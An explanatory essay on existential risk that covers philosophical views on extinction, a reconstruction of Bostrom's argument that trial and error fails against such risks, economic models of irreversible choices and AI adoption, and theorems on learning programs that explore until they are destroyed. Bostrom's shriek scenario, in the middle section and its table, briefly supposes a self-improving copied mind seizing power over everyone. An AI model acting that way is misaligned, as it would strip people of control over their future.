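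Deaths may not explain everything that people find terrible about extinction. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference is that others will outlive them. Samuel Scheffler argues in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that this matters to people who are alive now, because the prospect of humanity's imminent disappearance is a greater threat to their ability to value other things than the prospect of their own deaths. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept this reason, because the harm falls on living people. But it applies only if they know that the end is coming, so it would not apply to a sudden accident that killed everyone before they could despair.

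### Humanity as something to preserve

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) looks for a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on adding happy lives. He argues that in many cases an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. But he thinks humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to help humanity last. In the paper's notes, he groups humanity with things such as languages and species, which can survive for a long time if people care for them.

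Frick's view, like Parfit's, gives special importance to the deaths of the last 1 percent, because a species with a few survivors can still continue. But it does not make extinction a million times worse than a smaller war, because it does not require humanity's value to grow with the number of people who will ever live. It also suggests a different answer to anyone who would risk extinction for knowledge. People who cherish something do not normally risk it on an experiment, even at good odds. The strength of this answer is unclear, because Frick deliberately leaves open how weighty the reasons to preserve humanity are. His view adds a reason against risking extinction to the objection that everyone alive would die, but it does not establish how small a risk must be to be acceptable.

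Frick's neutrality about extra lives is controversial. His notes quote the philosopher John Broome, who argues that the absence of so many future people must be either good or bad, not neutral. Broome finds "bad" more plausible, but says philosophers have a lot of work to do before they can be sure.

### McMahan and Roberts on people who never exist

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in a 2024 paper that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. In a conference paper, *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) replied that McMahan had not fully explained why.

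McMahan starts with a thought experiment by Jonathan Glover in which everyone takes a pill that makes their life as good as possible but leaves them infertile, so they become the last generation. In Roberts's illustration, the pill raises the wellbeing of living people from 8 to 10 but prevents many future lives that would also have had a wellbeing of 10. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes the world worse. Since the pill harms nobody alive, he concludes that the people who will never exist must matter for their own sakes.

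Roberts agrees that people who never come to exist matter, and that a happy life would have benefited them. But she thinks McMahan still has to show that their *loss* counts. She proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. By this test, the loss to a child whose parents mistreat it counts, and the parents cannot make up for it by having twenty happy children, but the loss to a child they never conceive does not count. Roberts therefore thinks that, other things being equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, with some restrictions for cases where the future people could have had even better lives.

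In McMahan's second example, settlers could fill a distant planet with people, most of whom would have good lives, though a smaller number would be miserable. If only the misery counts, it seems that nobody may populate the planet, which is hard to believe. Roberts answers that the settlers may do so because each possible person has a good chance of a good life, just as a parent may take a gamble that will probably help a child. Yet she accepts that the populated planet, with its miserable inhabitants, is a worse outcome than the empty one. This is a serious problem for her view, because some future people on Earth will surely be miserable too, which seems to make painless extinction the better outcome, even if people may prevent it.

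McMahan acknowledges a problem with his position. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe, but if the reason to create them is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

Nobody dies in either thought experiment, but a war or a failed experiment that killed everyone would take years of life from people who exist. Roberts counts that loss in full, so she and McMahan can both condemn a reckless risk to everyone now alive. They disagree about how bad extinction is in itself, which affects how much living people should sacrifice to prevent it. Roberts worries that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, people might have to accept much worse lives for themselves and all their descendants in exchange for even the tiniest chance that humanity will survive forever.

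## Bostrom's 2002 argument, premise by premise

Parfit and Sagan were concerned with how much extinction would destroy. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom took up that concern and added that people cannot manage a threat to all of humanity by trial and error. He made this claim in one short paragraph in section 2, and later writers have repeated it in nearly the same words.

### The argument in section 2

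Bostrom first explains that people learned to manage risk through trial and error. They have long experience of dangerous animals, hostile tribes, droughts, earthquakes, wars and epidemics, and shorter experience of industrial accidents such as Chernobyl. These kinds of disaster have happened many times and shaped people's attitudes to danger. They were terrible for the victims, but Bostrom calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because none of them decided the long-term fate of the species.

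Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the very rare impact of a large asteroid or comet. Neither evolution nor culture has therefore equipped people to deal with such risks. He argues that trial and error, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from the experience, cannot work for them because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He wants people to anticipate new types of threat and take decisive preventive action, even when it requires moral and economic sacrifices.

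The history explains why people are unprepared, but the conclusion does not depend on how recent the risks are. A species that had faced existential risks for a million years would, like humanity, have no experience of an existential disaster, because it would have escaped every one.

### The missing premise

Bostrom does not set out his reasoning in steps. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Managing a risk by trial and error means letting failures happen, learning from them and trying again.
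2. After an existential disaster, nobody can learn from it and try again.
3. So nobody can manage an existential risk by waiting for the disaster and learning from it.
4. Nothing short of the disaster can teach people enough to prevent it.
5. So trial and error is no use against existential risks.
6. Existential disasters are bad enough that people should try to prevent them.
7. So people must rely on foresight, and act before anything goes wrong.

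Section 2 states or clearly implies every step except step 4, and step 5 does not follow without step 4. A climber can learn a great deal from short falls on a rope, even though she cannot learn from a fall that kills her. Step 4 would be true if there were no survivable trials, or if the lessons from survivable trials did not transfer to the critical try.

Whether Bostrom needs this step depends on what he means by trial and error. If he means waiting for an existential disaster and then reacting, he can stop at step 3, which is true but rules out only a policy that hardly anyone would defend. If he means learning from failures of any size, he has to defend step 4. In the paper's policy section he lists "the futility of the trial-and-error approach" among the features of existential risks, which sounds like the broader claim, but a footnote supports the narrower one.

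In footnote 5, Bostrom qualifies his remark that people have never witnessed an existential disaster. He says they have experienced milder versions of some of these risks, and that impacts by smaller meteors help to "quantify the probability of the larger event". Small bodies hit the Earth much more often than large ones, so scientists can work out how quickly the frequency falls as size increases and extend the trend to impacts larger than any that people have seen. The body that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 was about 60 metres across and felled trees within 40 kilometres. Bostrom gives an estimate of about one impact every half a million years for bodies at least 1 kilometre across, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. He thinks a body would probably have to be between 3 and 10 kilometres across to kill everyone, so the chance of extinction is lower.

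Bostrom ends the footnote by saying that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent, which is the closest he comes to step 4. This is a claim about what has happened so far, so it needs checking for each risk separately, and his own examples make it look too strong. In his entry on engineered diseases, he describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones. He concludes that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier and that scientists publish such findings too freely. Both lessons come from an error that harmed no people. It is uncertain how well they apply to a human epidemic, but they are evidence that people can learn something about an existential risk from a survivable trial.

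Bostrom's argument is stronger as a claim about when to act than as a claim about how to learn, because people can act before a disaster and still base their decisions on earlier accidents. Later in the paper he writes that waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger is not an option, because "it might itself be the end". The word "might" improves the argument because he no longer has to show that every accident with a dangerous technology would be terminal, or that smaller accidents would teach nothing. He only has to show that people cannot tell beforehand whether they will survive the next one.

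Acting on foresight has problems too. Bostrom notes that people predicted the US-Soviet nuclear arms race, and it happened anyway. Acting on a mistaken forecast can also do great harm. He argues that a powerful country may have to attack another that insists on developing a technology likely to destroy the world. If the attackers had misjudged the technology, they would have killed people needlessly. They might never find out, because after the attack it would be hard to tell whether the technology would have caused a disaster.

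Bostrom estimated the likelihood of an existential disaster separately, from a survey of particular risks and some general arguments. In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability below 25 percent, though he thought even 1 percent would deserve very serious attention.

### Institutions, public goods and future generations

Bostrom lists three other ways existential risks are special. Only his point about institutions depends on what people have been able to learn.

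Bostrom warns that people cannot necessarily rely on the institutions, moral norms and security policies they developed for other risks. His word "necessarily" implies that some of them may still work. For instance, engineers can still test parts separately when they build a machine that could kill everyone, but regulators cannot wait for it to fail before they act, as they might wait for a crash before grounding a fleet. He also suspects that people fear existential disasters less than they should, simply because they have never seen one.

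Bostrom next argues that reducing existential risk is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Suppose a programme to track asteroids would cost $5 billion and be worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives 1 percent of the benefit would get only $1 billion in return for paying the full cost, so it has a reason to wait for others to pay. Bostrom concludes that countries may have to act together, and that respect for national sovereignty does not excuse inaction against a major threat. The incentive to wait would remain even if people could learn from an existential disaster, and it also affects endurable problems such as air pollution.

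Finally, Bostrom says that counting future generations multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much people discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the entire future, however long, is worth about as much as a hundred years like the present one. With no discounting, Parfit's billion years would be worth ten million times as much.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

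Step 2 fits a bang best, because in Bostrom's other three classes of existential disaster someone survives at least for a time. In those classes, any obstacle to trial and error must be something other than a lack of survivors.

In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of people greatly enhanced by technology. In *Democratising Risk*, the researchers Cremer and Kemp call his definitions of existential risk techno-utopian, and someone who does not want such a future may not regard every crunch as a disaster. But one of Bostrom's examples should worry almost anyone. If civilisation collapsed after people had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, the survivors might be unable to rebuild it. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly imagines a ruined environment that reduces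 people to foraging forever. These survivors could fully understand their ancestors' mistake and still be unable to use the lesson. Bostrom adds that rebuilding might be easier if plenty of technical information survived, so the knowledge people recorded before the collapse could determine whether it was permanent.

Another of his crunches, "technological arrest", does not fit the argument. In this scenario, people never achieve posthumanity because the transition is too difficult. By Bostrom's definition this is an existential disaster, but people can keep experimenting and learning from their errors for as long as they exist.

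A shriek is a future in which posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In one example, someone copies a human mind into a computer, and the copy improves itself so quickly that it gains power over everyone else and stops them from doing the same. In another, a repressive world government prevents its victims from using anything they have learned.

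In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. Bostrom's main example is evolution. If the beings that reproduce fastest are those that spend nothing on art, friendship or enjoyment, they may eventually replace all the others. This could take a very long time, but Bostrom thinks there may still be little opportunity for correction, because the process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it had begun. He suggests that the only feasible way to avoid this may be to prevent the process from starting.

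How long a decline lasts therefore matters less than whether people notice it while they can still reverse it. Someone drifting down a river may be an hour from a waterfall, but the hour does not help her if she first hears the waterfall when the current is too strong to row against. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a similar version of global warming, in which greenhouse gases build up for years with little visible harm before temperatures rise abruptly.

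The thinning of the ozone layer is a real problem that people noticed in time, and Bostrom's grid lists it as an endurable risk. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, objects that people can call it endurable only in hindsight. He thinks the damage might have become the main cause of an existential catastrophe if nobody had recognised the ozone hole in the 1980s, or if the international agreement to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals had failed. Burton offers no evidence that the damage would have gone that far, but he is right that an endurable problem and an existential one can be stages of the same process, and that people can sometimes prevent the later stage by reacting to the earlier one. Trial and error can therefore work for slow processes of this kind.

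### Risks without a hostile agent

The table sorts the risks Bostrom lists by whether they require a hostile actor. It leaves out his catch-all entries for unforeseen disasters and his entries on superintelligence, where writers disagree about what would count as hostility.

| Class | Requires a hostile agent | Possible with or without one | No hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Deliberate misuse of self-replicating microscopic robots | Nuclear war; an engineered virus; the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people unknowingly live | Accidental release of such robots; a physics experiment; natural disease; an asteroid or comet; runaway global warming |
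| Crunches | | Stagnation under a world government or another fixed social order | Exhausted resources; evolution towards lower intelligence; technological arrest |
| Shrieks | Takeover by a copied mind; a repressive world government | | |
| Whimpers | | Conquest or accidental destruction by aliens | Evolution that erodes what people value |

Nine of the seventeen scenarios involve no hostile agent. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it, just as a war would, so step 2 does not require a hostile agent.

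Hostile agents matter more to Bostrom's view of which disasters are likely. He ranked the bangs roughly by how probable he thought they were, though he meant the order as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of the robots came first and nuclear war second, while all five bangs without a hostile agent came in the lower part. He worried less about accidental release of the robots than about misuse because engineers could take precautions, such as making the robots depend on a rare chemical not found in nature.

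### Burton on learning how to learn

Burton restates the argument using the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's distinction between two levels of learning. At the first level, a person or animal solves a particular problem by trial and error. At the second, which Bateson called deutero-learning, they form habits that help with a whole class of problems. A child who has done many jigsaws, for example, starts a new one by looking for the edge pieces. Such habits are valuable because they reduce errors, and in Bateson's words, "error is always biologically and/or psychically expensive".

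According to Burton, existential risk prevents both levels of learning. People cannot learn from one existential disaster, so they cannot go through a series of them and develop good habits for dealing with the next. They need the benefits of deutero-learning without the experience that normally produces it. Burton calls this "a problem of third-order learning". This adds to Bostrom's point about institutions, since accident investigation boards and safety codes are formal versions of such habits.

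The gap in Bostrom's argument reappears here, because people can form habits on one class of problems and use them on another. Burton himself expects any solution to draw on abilities such as abstract reasoning, which people acquired through thousands of years of deutero-learning. But people have no way to find out how well these habits work against existential risks. A child can see whether starting with the edges helped, but a civilisation cannot judge its precautions by its own survival because of the selection effect. Burton also warns, following Bateson, that habits save effort partly because people do not examine them, so those who rely on a habit may not notice that it no longer fits.

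### The restatements of 2013, 2019 and 2020

Bostrom changed the argument very little in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). As Burton quotes him, he still held that "there is no opportunity to learn from failure" and that people must replace the reactive approach with a proactive one. He did revise the grid of risks, adding harms that affect many or all future generations and replacing "terminal" with "crushing", which better suits disasters that leave survivors.

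In his 2013 paper, Bostrom put more weight on the stakes, suggesting that one might value even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives. Burton is suspicious of such comparisons, because people have often caused mass death in the name of a greater good. Bostrom also hoped that general improvements, including better education and prediction markets, would help. In a prediction market, people bet on future events and lose money if they bet badly. Forecasters would have to improve their methods by betting on events smaller than extinction, so Bostrom's hope relies on lessons from those events applying to extinction, which his statement about failure seems to rule out.

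In his 2019 paper, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that, if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger than they are now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

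Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or something equally bad, such as world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. A disaster that killed 15 percent of people would cause more than a billion deaths, but it would leave billions of survivors who could learn from it. Bostrom argues that they may still learn too slowly, or be unable to act on what they know.

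Bostrom gives trial and error a real role in this paper. In one thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that after such bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support extreme measures to prevent more attacks. He calls events like these "warning shots", and fears that without them people may never find the will to act. But a warning can come too late, because a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, and a dangerous technique could be used within hours or days of its discovery. Knowing about a danger is not always enough either. Both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

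Bostrom also recognises that the remedy could be irreversible. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the regime might never let people try alternatives that could turn out better. Setting up such a government to escape one critical try would then be another critical try. Giving up all technological development would not avoid the problem either, because he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He says his paper gives a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance but does not establish that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

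The best-known restatement is by Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*. He writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error". Because they allow no second chances, he argues, people need institutions to ensure that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe in its entire future. Institutions that have to last for thousands of years will need to correct their own smaller mistakes, so they would still rely partly on trial and error.

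Ord opens the book with a near miss. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its captain, thinking that war might already have begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On the other three submarines, the consent of the captain and political officer would have been enough to fire it. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be aboard this one, and he refused. Anyone who concludes from this incident that two frightened officers should not be able to start a nuclear war is learning from a trial that humanity survived.

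People can easily overlook this kind of learning when they shorten the argument. Reviewing Ord's book in The Spectator, the journalist Tom Chivers writes that people cannot learn by trial and error how to avoid risks that by definition can happen only once. An existential disaster can happen only once, but people can run the risk of one many times and survive, as they did in 1962.

In March 2020, Ord described a different limit on trial and error in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*. He did not consider COVID-19 a plausible threat to humanity's existence, but he said that people learn well from an error only while they still feel its sting, which may last a few election cycles or sometimes a few generations. After that, governments find it hard to keep paying for defences, so trial and error works badly even against survivable disasters that happen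 about once a century. Survivors can at least guard against forgetting by keeping good records and holding regular drills.

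## The mathematics of learning when one mistake is final

Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot handle a threat to all of humanity, and simple arithmetic shows how large a handicap this is. Economists and computer scientists have also worked out what to do when some mistakes are permanent and nobody knows which ones. Their answers depend mainly on whether people can learn about a mistake without making it.

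### One attempt or many

Suppose each attempt at a task fails with probability f. If people can survive failure, they can keep trying until they succeed, which takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. If the first failure is final, their chance of ever succeeding is 1 − f. When f is 90 percent, success takes ten attempts on average if people can keep trying, but they have only a 10 percent chance of ever succeeding if the first failure ends their attempts.

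This comparison leaves out learning. Suppose each failure halves the chance that the next attempt fails, from 90 percent to 45, then to 22.5, and so on. People who survive their failures now need only about 2.4 attempts on average to succeed. If the first failure is terminal, the chance of success is still 10 percent, because nobody gets to use the lesson.

People in that position can improve their odds only by lowering f before the critical try. If three survivable trials each halved f, and the lessons transferred perfectly, f would fall to about 11 percent and the chance of success would rise to 89 percent. If none of the lessons transferred, the chance of success would stay at 10 percent. Bostrom's argument is missing the premise that nothing short of the disaster can teach people enough, which here means that survivable trials leave f too high.

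### Surviving a risk that keeps returning

Many dangers return every year. If the chance of a terminal failure is p each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years.

| Annual risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
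| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Any constant annual risk of extinction, however small, eventually brings the chance of survival close to zero. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, people must keep reducing the risk fast enough that the annual risks add up to a finite total. If the risk started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 82 percent. A risk can shrink towards zero and still fall too slowly. If the risk in year t were 1/t, starting from year 2, the chance of surviving to the end of year T would be only 1/T. With a risk of 1/t², the chance would never fall below one half.

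The formula also needs the true value of p, which people rarely know, and using an average instead can give the wrong answer. If the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 percent, the average is 0.1 percent, which gives about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. The correct figure is about 57 percent, because there may be no danger at all. Past survival is a poor guide to which case is true because of the selection effect.

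None of these calculations involves an adversary. The risk could come from asteroids, and the numbers would be the same.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when its future value is uncertain. They found that people who expect to learn more later have an extra reason to put off a choice they cannot undo. The economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

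In a simple example, an activity yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. It has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it yields no benefit and causes a permanent loss of 300. People who wait will know by the start of the second period whether it is safe.

Acting now: 95% × 20 − 5% × 300 = 19 − 15 = 4

Waiting: 95% × 10 = 9.5

Waiting gives up the first period's income but lets people avoid the loss altogether, since they act only if the activity turns out to be safe. Two changes to the example reverse the answer:

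| Loss if harmful | How people learn the truth | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, permanent | By waiting | 4 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 30, because people can stop the harm | By waiting | 17.5 | 9.5 | Act now |
| 300, permanent | Only by acting | 4 | 0 | Act now |

In the second row, the mistake does little enough harm that ordinary trial and error works well. In the third row, people learn nothing by waiting. Starting in the second period would then be worth 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so they would never start, and waiting is worth zero.

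In the third row, the knowledge gained by acting is useless, because people learn that the activity is harmful only after they have lost the 300. The row is therefore not a case for experimenting. Acting is best there only because the gamble is favourable on average and waiting does not improve it. If the loss were 400, acting now would be worth −1, and people should never start the activity.

The effect does not depend on a dislike of risk, because every figure is a plain average. Someone who ignored the chance to learn would act whenever the probability of harm was below 6.25 percent, while someone who considered it would act only below about 3.2 percent. Between those two figures, the chance to learn changes the decision. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the rule for business investment: a firm should make an irreversible investment only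 when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

Later economists found that the effect can fail when people choose how much to do, not just whether to act. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later. Caution can also be irreversible. Bostrom feared that this might be true of a protective world government. When both choices are hard to undo, irreversibility alone does not favour either.

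The example does not depend on anyone dying, because irreversible harm is enough to make waiting valuable. Extinction is the case where the loss is largest. Parfit and his critics disagree about how large that loss is, which is a question about value.

People may also be able to test the activity safely before deciding. In the example, a test that cost 1 and revealed the truth immediately would be worth 18, far more than either acting or waiting. A test that caught a real harm only half the time would be worth 10.5, still slightly better than waiting. One that never caught it would be worth 3, because people would pay for the test and then take the original gamble. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds a policy around such tests. A regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial in a restricted setting, after which it permits general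 release or withdraws the product.

### Adopting a technology whose harms are unknown

Economists have recently applied this reasoning to whole economies. Most had AI in mind, but their equations would fit any widely useful technology with uncertain dangers.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

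In their numerical illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each quiet year is mildly good news. A disaster that was coming would have a 37 percent chance of still not having happened after 20 years, so by then the probability that one is coming has fallen to:

(20% × 37%) / (20% × 37% + 80%) ≈ 8%

After 40 quiet years it is about 3 percent. Gradual adoption is therefore best, beginning with the sectors where the technology could do the least damage. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

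More surprisingly, if the new technology grows at 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage grows at the same rate as the technology. They discount the future at 4 percent a year, so a loss growing at 2.6 percent has a present value of about 71 times its first year's size, and one growing at 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

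The 60-year figure is fragile because it depends on a gap of only 0.2 percentage points between the growth rate and the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values are enormously uncertain. The paradox also disappears if the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits. The case for going slowly is more robust than the timetable, but it assumes that people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman made that assumption for simplicity and left learning from early adoption to later work.

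*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using the technology. In its two-period model, someone using the technology at half scale has a 50 percent chance of discovering a hidden harm, and someone using it at full scale is certain to discover it. If people can withdraw the technology, they should either adopt it fully at once or not at all. Full adoption can be right even if they expect a loss in the first period, because they will then know whether to keep using the technology in the second.

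If they cannot withdraw it, the answer depends on how hopeful they were initially. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period, with a 5 percent chance that it also causes damage in each period. The figures below are calculated from Gans's assumed payoffs, without discounting.

| Damage per period | Best plan with no learning | Best first-period scale with learning by use | Value of that plan |
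|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | Full adoption, worth 1 | 53% | 3.0 |
| 210 | No adoption, worth 0 | 48% | 1.8 |

The chance to learn makes people more cautious when the damage is 190 and the technology is a slightly good bet, but bolder when the damage is 210 and it is a slightly bad bet. In both cases, they start at about half scale and expand only if no harm appears.

This plan works because half the use does half the damage, but extinction cannot be partial. If one leak of a pathogen could kill everyone, a small laboratory handling it may carry much of the risk of a large one. Gans's argument for early use is strong for harms such as misinformation, which he mainly has in mind, but it applies to terminal failures only if humanity would survive the small-scale version.

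Gans also argues that people can sometimes learn about a technology before it is in general use. Laboratory tests work for medicines and building materials because these behave similarly in the laboratory and outside it. Tests work less well when a technology changes how people behave, since an algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still alter a society that adopts it. Gans suggests keeping alternative designs available so that people who discover a harm have something to switch to. He cites nuclear power as an example of the danger, because early choices made for military reasons locked the industry into particular reactor designs.

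*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and some side effects appear only after the technology has operated at a large enough scale for long enough. A short trial at large scale or a long trial at small scale may therefore miss a harm. The firm also cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success.

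They propose a speed limit, under which the regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm itself. They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across everything the firm might privately know and every preference the model allows it to have. This is because a firm this eager will go slower than the cap only if it has good reason for caution, and society then benefits from its caution too. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that a regulator would never later have reason to change.

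In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, disaster arrives at random, and in Gans's, the harm is a fixed but unknown fact. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm with its own interests, but the technology is not trying to deceive anyone. The models therefore justify caution without assuming an adversary. They also assume that society survives the disaster. This matters to Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning, in which years without a disaster are reassuring because people would have been alive to notice one.

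### Programs that try everything

Computer scientists who study learning prove theorems about how well a program will perform in an unfamiliar environment. They often measure its "regret", the gap between the reward it collects and the reward a better strategy would have collected. A typical theorem guarantees that average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the program gains experience. Total regret can keep growing, so such a guarantee is reassuring only if no single mistake does too much harm.

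Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* illustrates the problem with a choice between two actions that the program cannot tell apart beforehand. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. After choosing, the program can find out which action was right, but it can never go back, and no method of learning can guarantee it better than an even chance of choosing correctly.

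Researchers usually exclude such cases by assumption. They may return the program to its starting point after each attempt, or assume that the environment is "ergodic", which means that the program can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from any failure.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied programs that must eventually perform as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard, called asymptotic optimality, compares a program with the best anyone could do from its current position, so a program that has fallen into a trap can still meet the standard by doing as well as possible within the trap.

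Even so, a program that meets the standard has to keep trying everything. Suppose it tried an action ten times and then gave it up for good. There is a possible world, identical to the real one so far, in which an eleventh try would bring the highest possible reward forever. The program must perform well in that world too, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries.

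This proof assumes that the real environment never offers nearly perfect rewards for the rest of time, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven." A program that found such rewards could stop exploring.

If some course of action has at least a small chance ε of destroying the program, and the opportunity to take it keeps coming back, the program's chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for a yearly risk. As n grows without limit, that chance falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that the program will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose access to anything that could destroy it. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced machine in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself and still keep most of its power to act.

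The damage in this theorem comes from the program's own policy of endless exploration, not from a hostile environment. But the theorem is about infinite time and does not predict when the disaster will happen. It also applies only to programs that never give up on an option, and people can give up. For example, one of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although this meant that he might be missing something wonderful.

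A program can make the same kind of choice if it weighs the likely gains from exploring against the losses. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of one half. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1 in 103, and the program should stop trying. It may then miss the reward if the date comes later.

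Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, which closely fits the theorem. A civilisation that never stops trying every technology it can resembles a program that never stops exploring, and a black ball, meaning an invention that does permanent harm, would eventually ruin it. The theorem does not show that humanity must behave this way.

### Asking for help

Both groups of computer scientists tried to make learning safer by giving the program a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed a program called Mentee, which lets its mentor choose the action whenever the expected gain in information is large enough. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero.

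They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares containing rewards and permanent traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three programs that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The proof shows that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief.

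In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model survival directly. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving every round. The learning program never sees these probabilities. It can only ask a mentor what to do, and it should need to ask less and less often. Its overall chance of survival should approach the mentor's, which is a much stricter goal than a falling average shortfall per round.

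They first proved that this is impossible in general. If the share of rounds in which the program asks for help falls to zero, in the worst case the program becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a coin toss decides which is which. Advice about one section doesn't help with any other. The program asks too few questions to cover most of the sections, so it has to guess in the ones it didn't ask about, and about half of those guesses are wrong.

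With 1,000 sections and the paper's standard limit on how quickly danger can rise, a program that guessed everywhere would face an average risk of about 1 in 8,000 per round. It would have roughly a 37 percent chance of surviving 8,000 rounds and practically no chance of surviving a million. A thousand well-placed questions would remove this danger. The proof prevents this by making the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

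In this setting, situations arrive at random, the dangers stay the same in every round, the mentor is helpful, and no adversary reacts to the program. The result would hold even if the program knew in advance every situation it would face, because ignorance of the dangers, small risks and many rounds are enough to produce it.

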